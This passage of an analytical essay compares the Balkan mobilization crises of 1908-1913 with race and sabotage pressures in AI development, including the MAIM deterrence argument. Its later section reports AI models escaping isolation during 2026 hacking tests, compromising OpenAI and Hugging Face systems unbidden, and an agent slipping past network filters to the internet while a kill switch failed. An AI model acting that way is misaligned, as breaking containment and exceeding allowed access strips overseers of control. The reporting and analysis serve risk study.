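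A step-by-step mobilization can also undermine a settlement. *Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (Travlos 2019) summarizes the political scientist Ahmer Tarar's argument that a state which accepts a bargain today may face a stronger opponent and a larger demand tomorrow. If the opponent's mobilization shifts the balance of power far enough, the state may prefer to fight at once. In March 1913 Austria-Hungary and Russia reduced this danger by sending men home at the same time, but Serbia had no such protection while Austria-Hungary's southern corps stayed reinforced.

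### Evidence from many wars

Preemptive wars are rare. In 1995 Dan Reiter counted only three in a century, according to the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967. One likely reason is that attacking first makes a state look like the aggressor, a prospect that worried Berchtold in December 1912.

Reiter's count of preemptive wars cannot settle the dispute about automatic war. It leaves out the crises in which governments felt pressure to strike first but did not, so it cannot show how dangerous that pressure is. It also includes the First World War, which shows that a rare type of war can still be disastrous.

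The evidence also only partly supports the idea behind Van Evera's argument, that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compares this idea with the history of European wars and calls the evidence "decidedly mixed". Two facts favour the idea, though neither directly concerns mobilization: the great powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest very difficult, and neighbours have fought each other much more often than states without a common border.

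Travlos studied public mobilizations by weak states that hope stronger powers will step in and force their opponent to make concessions, a strategy he calls "compellence via proxy". He asked why some of these governments can back down when nobody helps them, while others end up in a war they are likely to lose. He expected the answer to depend on how many supporters a government needs to stay in power. A government can replace a very small group of supporters, and a very large group finds it hard to organize against the government, so one that relies on a medium-sized group would be the most likely to have trouble backing down.

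He collected 68 public mobilizations since 1816 that might have been attempts to bargain. He counted only call-ups that drew in civilians, because an alert for soldiers already in barracks disrupts society much less. Sixteen led to war and 52 did not. The size of the supporting group made no clear difference to whether war followed. The p-values were 0.78 when he measured the group in the year before the outcome and 0.65 when he measured it in the same year, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. But with only sixteen wars spread over five sizes of group, the test could have detected only a large effect.

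About one in four of the mobilizations in Travlos's data led to war, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often mobilization leads to war. Travlos included the mobilizations without war from two large datasets but drew only a random sample of 133 wars, so he probably missed many mobilizations that led to fighting. He also left out cases in which war followed so quickly that the government was probably preparing for it all along, which removed seven of fifteen cases for 1900–1930. These quick wars matter most for the claim that mobilization leads automatically to war. He also excluded mobilizations in response to a war between other states, which would probably rule out the Austro-Hungarian and Russian measures of 1912–13.

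He also examined six mobilizations by Greece and Serbia.

| Mobilization | Extent | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1878 | Full | 7 days | No war and no immediate gain |
| Greece, 1880–81 | Full | More than seven months | No war; Greece gained Thessaly |
| Serbia, 1885 | Partial | 54 days before war | Defeat by Bulgaria |
| Greece, 1885–86 | Full | 148 days | A naval blockade by the great powers and no gain |
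| Greece, 1897 | Full | 58 days before war | Defeat by the Ottoman Empire |
| Serbia, 1908–09 | Full, according to Travlos | 174 days | No war and no gain |

Greece succeeded in 1880–81 because the great powers had already awarded it the land it demanded. In 1908 Serbia asked for compensation that Austria-Hungary and Germany opposed and Russia would not fight for. Pressure from nationalist societies does not explain the different outcomes. One society pushed Greece towards war in 1897, and Narodna Odbrana put similar pressure on the Serbian government in 1908, but the Serbian government resisted it.

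Travlos treats the Serbian case as a full mobilization, which is probably an overstatement. His own figure for Serbia's strength is 30,000 men, and Manojlovic's figure of 20,000 reservists also suggests a smaller call-up. The call-up was partly an appeal to the great powers, but it also served to protect the government from an invasion or a coup. The case does show that a weak state could keep extra men under arms for almost six months, fail to get what it wanted, and still avoid a war.

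### The mobilizations of 1908 to 1913 compared

The table below covers the measures that ended peacefully and two mobilizations that led to war. Romania mobilized in early July 1913, shortly after Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece in a dispute over the land the three had taken from the Ottomans.

| Actor and date | Measure | Opponent's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, October 1908 | Called up about 20,000 reservists | Austria-Hungary sent 15 battalions south over two months | Serbia gave way in March 1909 and promised to reduce its army |
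| Austria-Hungary, spring 1909 | Sent 14 more battalions and raised its southern units to war strength | Russia did not mobilize | Austria-Hungary returned the units to peacetime strength |
| Balkan League, 30 September 1912 | Mobilized all four armies | The Ottoman Empire mobilized within days | War from 8 October |
| Russia, autumn 1912 | Held a trial mobilization and retained its oldest conscripts | Austria-Hungary reinforced Galicia after about six weeks | Both powers released men in March 1913 |
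| Russia, 22–23 November 1912 | Prepared a partial mobilization | None, since the telegrams never went out | The Tsar withdrew the order |
| Austria-Hungary, December 1912 | Brought two southern corps to readiness for war | Serbia gave up the port; Russia kept its conscripts | The men went home in the summer of 1913 |
| Austria-Hungary, May 1913 | Called up 48,000 Bosnian reservists | Montenegro agreed to leave Scutari | Austria-Hungary released the men after six days |
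| Romania, July 1913 | Mobilized against Bulgaria | Bulgaria, already fighting elsewhere, offered no serious resistance | Romania invaded within about a week and gained territory |

Mobilization makes war automatic only if moving first brings a large advantage, the opponent must respond at once, nobody can pause the mobilization, and full mobilization leads straight into an attack. Romania had a large advantage because Bulgaria was fighting another war, but it would have had much the same advantage if it had mobilized a few days later. Neither the Austro-Hungarian nor the Russian staff could show that a few days would decide a campaign between them.

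Opponents rarely had to respond to a mobilization immediately. Austria-Hungary waited for weeks in 1908 and again in 1912, and each time it responded with a smaller measure. The Ottoman Empire responded within days, but the Balkan allies had already decided to fight, so a slower response would not have prevented war.

Governments could also pause or reverse most of what they had begun. Serbia, Austria-Hungary and Russia all kept extra men in uniform for months and then released them. This is strong evidence against the claim that armies could not stop mobilizing once they had started, at least for retained conscripts and partial call-ups. It is weaker evidence about whether a government could stop once millions of men were on trains, because nobody tried to send such an army home.

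The governments of the Balkan League and Romania had chosen war before they called up their men. They went almost straight from full mobilization to war, but that does not show that the procedures forced them to attack. The Second Balkan War is a more troubling case because Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece still had large armies in the field after defeating the Ottomans, and they could attack each other without a long call-up. Both Bulgaria and Serbia wanted Russian support, but Russia held back for fear of losing one of them, as Travlos recounts, and in the end it lost Bulgaria.

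The comparison is limited mainly because the claim that mobilization automatically leads to war is about general mobilization by the great powers. Neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia ordered a general mobilization before July 1914, and Germany did not mobilize in any of these crises.

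## First-mover pressure in AI compared with the crises of 1908 to 1913

Writers on AI risk often cite 1914 as a warning that companies or states will rush ahead with dangerous systems because they fear a rival will go first. The crises that ended peacefully are also relevant, but how relevant depends on what the companies or states fear.

People who speak of an AI race usually mean the pressure to build first. RAND, an American research organization, has modelled this as a state's decision about whether to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The state weighs the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it expects. This decision does not involve attacking anyone, so its nearest equivalent before 1914 was the competition to enlarge armies, through measures such as the German army law of 1913 and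 Russia's Great Programme, rather than the mobilizations.

A government with a preventive motive would sabotage or attack a rival's AI project because it expected the rival to gain a decisive lead later. One with a preemptive motive would strike the rival's data centres because it believed its own were about to be struck.

The Balkan crises mostly resemble the preventive case, since Conrad's main argument for war was preventive. The winter of 1912–13 added only a little preemptive danger, because a few days' head start would not have decided a campaign. The crises are much weaker evidence about the pressure to build first. Austria-Hungary and Russia sent men home in March 1913, and both then enlarged their armies. AI rivals that agreed on a pause could likewise resume the race as soon as the pause ended.

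### The argument that a decisive lead would invite sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI will create preventive pressure between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which together would supply the working time of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

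The state that controlled such a process might gain what they call a strategic monopoly. It might, for example, learn to locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that left its enemies unable to retaliate. A rival would then have reason to intervene whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would put the rival at that state's mercy.

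Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rival would sabotage the project before it was complete, and that states which understood this would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rival could begin by spying, then secretly degrade the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. It could then escalate to bombing them or threatening other targets. The three think developers could not prevent this. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

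An attack on the state leading in AI is sometimes called preemptive, but the motive is preventive, because that state need not be planning an attack. A preemptive motive could develop later, for example if two states had each hidden malicious code in the other's systems. Each might then fear that the other would find and remove the code, or use its own first.

The three also expect rivalry to make the pressure to build first more dangerous. Officials who could not bear to lose to a rival might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of their AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

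Austria-Hungary's measures also rose in stages, from the "brown" reinforcement of 1908 to the "yellow" mobilization that it never ordered. In the early stages it only moved its own battalions within its own territory, whereas under MAIM every stage after spying damages something that belongs to the other side. Francis Joseph could send reservists home, but a government that had corrupted a rival's model could not undo the attack, even if it apologized or paid compensation.

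### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the threat of sabotage could slow a race, but not that it could hold back AI permanently. It also argues that MAIM could become unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, because only missiles would still be a credible threat. States would have lost the smaller measures that might have given them time to negotiate.

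*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and advise the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the first-strike inequality, resilience reduces the harm of being struck, so a government must think an attack more likely before striking first looks better than waiting. Russia's retained conscripts had a similar effect in 1912 but also alarmed Vienna, whereas a state could probably back up its power grid or patch its software without alarming anyone.

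*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would make states more or less likely to fight over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Leaders' beliefs matter a great deal. The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from RAND's version of this research, which is that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack. In 1912, Kokovtsov's belief that mobilization meant war helped keep Russia from mobilizing, whereas a belief that AI leads are decisive would make restraint harder.

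RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that circulated in Spanish, allows that not knowing what AGI will do might make preventive pressure especially strong. This uncertainty might instead discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date they cannot judge. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also disagree about timing, including whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

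The argument weakens if a lead would not last. RAND (2026) divides national competition over AI into five races, including reaching AGI, using AI in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy. A country could win one of these and lose another. Better hardware also does not directly produce better models. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Yet Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, place China at the frontier in AI models, citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

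This is fairly good evidence that a follower can stay close while people still direct most AI research, but weak evidence about a recursion, in which AI systems do the research themselves. A state could then use its extra chips to run more AI researchers, so the hardware gap might matter far more.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

AI companies have so far faced pressure to build first rather than the threat of attack, and OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer stopping despite that pressure. During tests of their hacking ability in the summer of 2026, its models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

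On 7 August OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer while OpenAI trained smaller models and studied their behaviour.

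Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its own policy had committed it to pause once a model reached the Critical level. This rule required restraint, whereas the Franco-Russian convention of 1892 committed both allies to mobilize when an enemy did. But OpenAI had to pause only until safeguards were ready, and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after its announcement.

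On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

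The pause ended on 1 October. Since then, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and how they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

OpenAI stopped both times because it feared what its own models might do, whereas Austria-Hungary and Russia stood down after bargaining with each other. The pauses therefore show that a leading company can interrupt its work despite competition, but not that two competitors can negotiate a halt.

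### The features that helped armies stand down

| Feature | In 1908–13 | In AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible steps | Partial call-ups and retained conscripts | Present within companies |
| Measures a rival could see | Most large measures became known despite censorship | Partly present |
| Time to answer | Weeks | Long for hardware, unknown for AI-led research |
| An official able to refuse | Emperors and some ministers | Present, but dependent on company leaders |
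| Allies who restrained | Germany in December 1912, and France | No close equivalent |
| A matched release | Austria-Hungary and Russia in March 1913 | No known example |

A company can stop its machines much faster than a government could stop an army. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system fails. In August OpenAI restarted its research jobs one by one as each met the new security requirements, so it had intermediate options between carrying on and stopping everything, as the Austro-Hungarian government had in 1908. The failure reported in September is a reason to treat the 35-second halt as a recent improvement rather than a long-tested safeguard.

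Rivals can see each other's data centres fairly well. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips that power would run. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Their 90 per cent range was 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity if their figure for that site is exact.

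An outsider could safely conclude from this that Colossus 2 was far larger. Estimates for a whole country are much less reliable. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of fifteen. Their own count was over 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States. That puts American capacity at less than three times China's, but power reveals little about how good the chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express the hope that the American government secretly had a credible estimate.

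Satellites also cannot show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Similarly, nobody in Galicia in 1912 could tell a defensive force from an offensive one by counting its men. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site obeyed agreed limits, but they call such systems speculative.

Even invited outsiders have trouble judging a developer's pace. In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse. METR has since published its own assessment of how much AI research and development at Anthropic was accelerating in October 2026.

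OpenAI has also admitted outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. These evaluators can make OpenAI's statements more believable. But a rival would learn only what they published, and a company often has the strongest commercial reason to hide the details a rival most wants to check.

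How long a rival could safely wait depends on whether hardware or research decides the race. A hardware lead would grow slowly enough for a government to watch it for years before it had to act. Cottier and Bye assume that chips take four months to go from sale to use, and they expect the Huawei site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Research is harder to predict. In 1912 the Russian staff could estimate within a few days how long its neighbours needed to mobilize, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how long an AI lead would take to become decisive. Austria-Hungary waited about six weeks to answer Russia's trial mobilization. If AI made research ten times faster, that much time would bring more than a year of progress at the old rate.

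Some officials at AI companies can still say no. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders resemble the Tsar more than Kokovtsov, because they have the final word and want the project to succeed. That did not prevent restraint in 1912 or 2026, but the Tsar later dismissed Kokovtsov, and company leaders can replace a cautious adviser just as easily.

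The parallel is weakest when it comes to allies. Germany could restrain Austria-Hungary in December 1912 because Vienna needed German help to fight Russia. No AI company depends on another developer in this way. Outside assessors can criticize OpenAI, but they have no comparable support to withhold. The parallel fits states with allies better, since a government planning to sabotage a rival might need its allies' support if the rival retaliated.

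AI companies have also reached nothing like the agreement of March 1913. The Next Web's report on the August pause, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, noted that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. A month later OpenAI called for companies and governments to control the pace of frontier AI together, but said its concrete proposals would come later. No rival is known to have matched either pause.

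### Soldiers, trained models and money

Standing down a mobilization reduced the force at the border by sending soldiers home, whereas a pause in AI training limits only how much capability grows. The company keeps the model it has already built and everything its researchers have learned, and nobody can recall a model that has been stolen or published.

The armies that stood down kept much of what they had gained, as a developer that pauses would, so the two cases differ less than they appear to. Austria-Hungary could recall its Galician reservists within about a week, and it still had the guns and equipment it had bought during the crisis. The Russian staff had learned that its railway line was exposed. The stand-down mainly provided time, because each army would have had to repeat a visible call-up before it could attack. A pause in AI training gives rivals less warning, because a developer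 can resume from a saved copy without their noticing.

Finance ministers in Vienna and Budapest also had a reason to support standing down that an AI company's finance department does not have for pausing. Austria-Hungary no longer had to feed and pay reservists once it released them, whereas an AI company that pauses still pays for chips and staff and may lose customers to a competitor. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and put the computing cost of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent of that of the work monitored.

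A company's pause is also poor evidence of how states would act. OpenAI risked revenue and prestige in 2026, but it did not have to fear invasion, and its decision did not bind Washington. A government that believed its survival was at stake might order a company to continue. A government could also stop several companies at once, which no single company can do.

### Whether the comparison is reassuring

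The record gives some support to the view that states and companies can resist first-mover pressure. Conrad was right that Russia would become stronger, but Francis Joseph still refused to attack on the basis of a forecast. Leaders who feared a rival's AI project would have an even less certain forecast to rely on. Austria-Hungary and Russia also reduced their forces despite imperfect information and while much of Albania's border was still in dispute. OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work twice in two months without waiting for a competitor to do the same, which would be hard to explain if the pressure to build first were irresistible. In the game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI can create conditions for rivals to cooperate. Austria-Hungary and Russia had a weaker common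 interest of this kind in avoiding a war that could bring revolution to either empire.

The same record also supports a more pessimistic view. In 1912 and 1913 the governments were arguing over a port, a few towns and their prestige. They could give way and survive, whereas a state that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance might see waiting as defeat. OpenAI gave up two weeks of one kind of training in August and eleven days of broader work in September, which is little evidence that any company would accept a year's delay. OpenAI's leaders might also regret such pauses if competitors gained from them, much as Conrad and Krobatin came to resent mobilizing without a lasting gain. Vienna's years of rejecting preventive war also did not stop the argument for it from carrying weight in Berlin in 1914.
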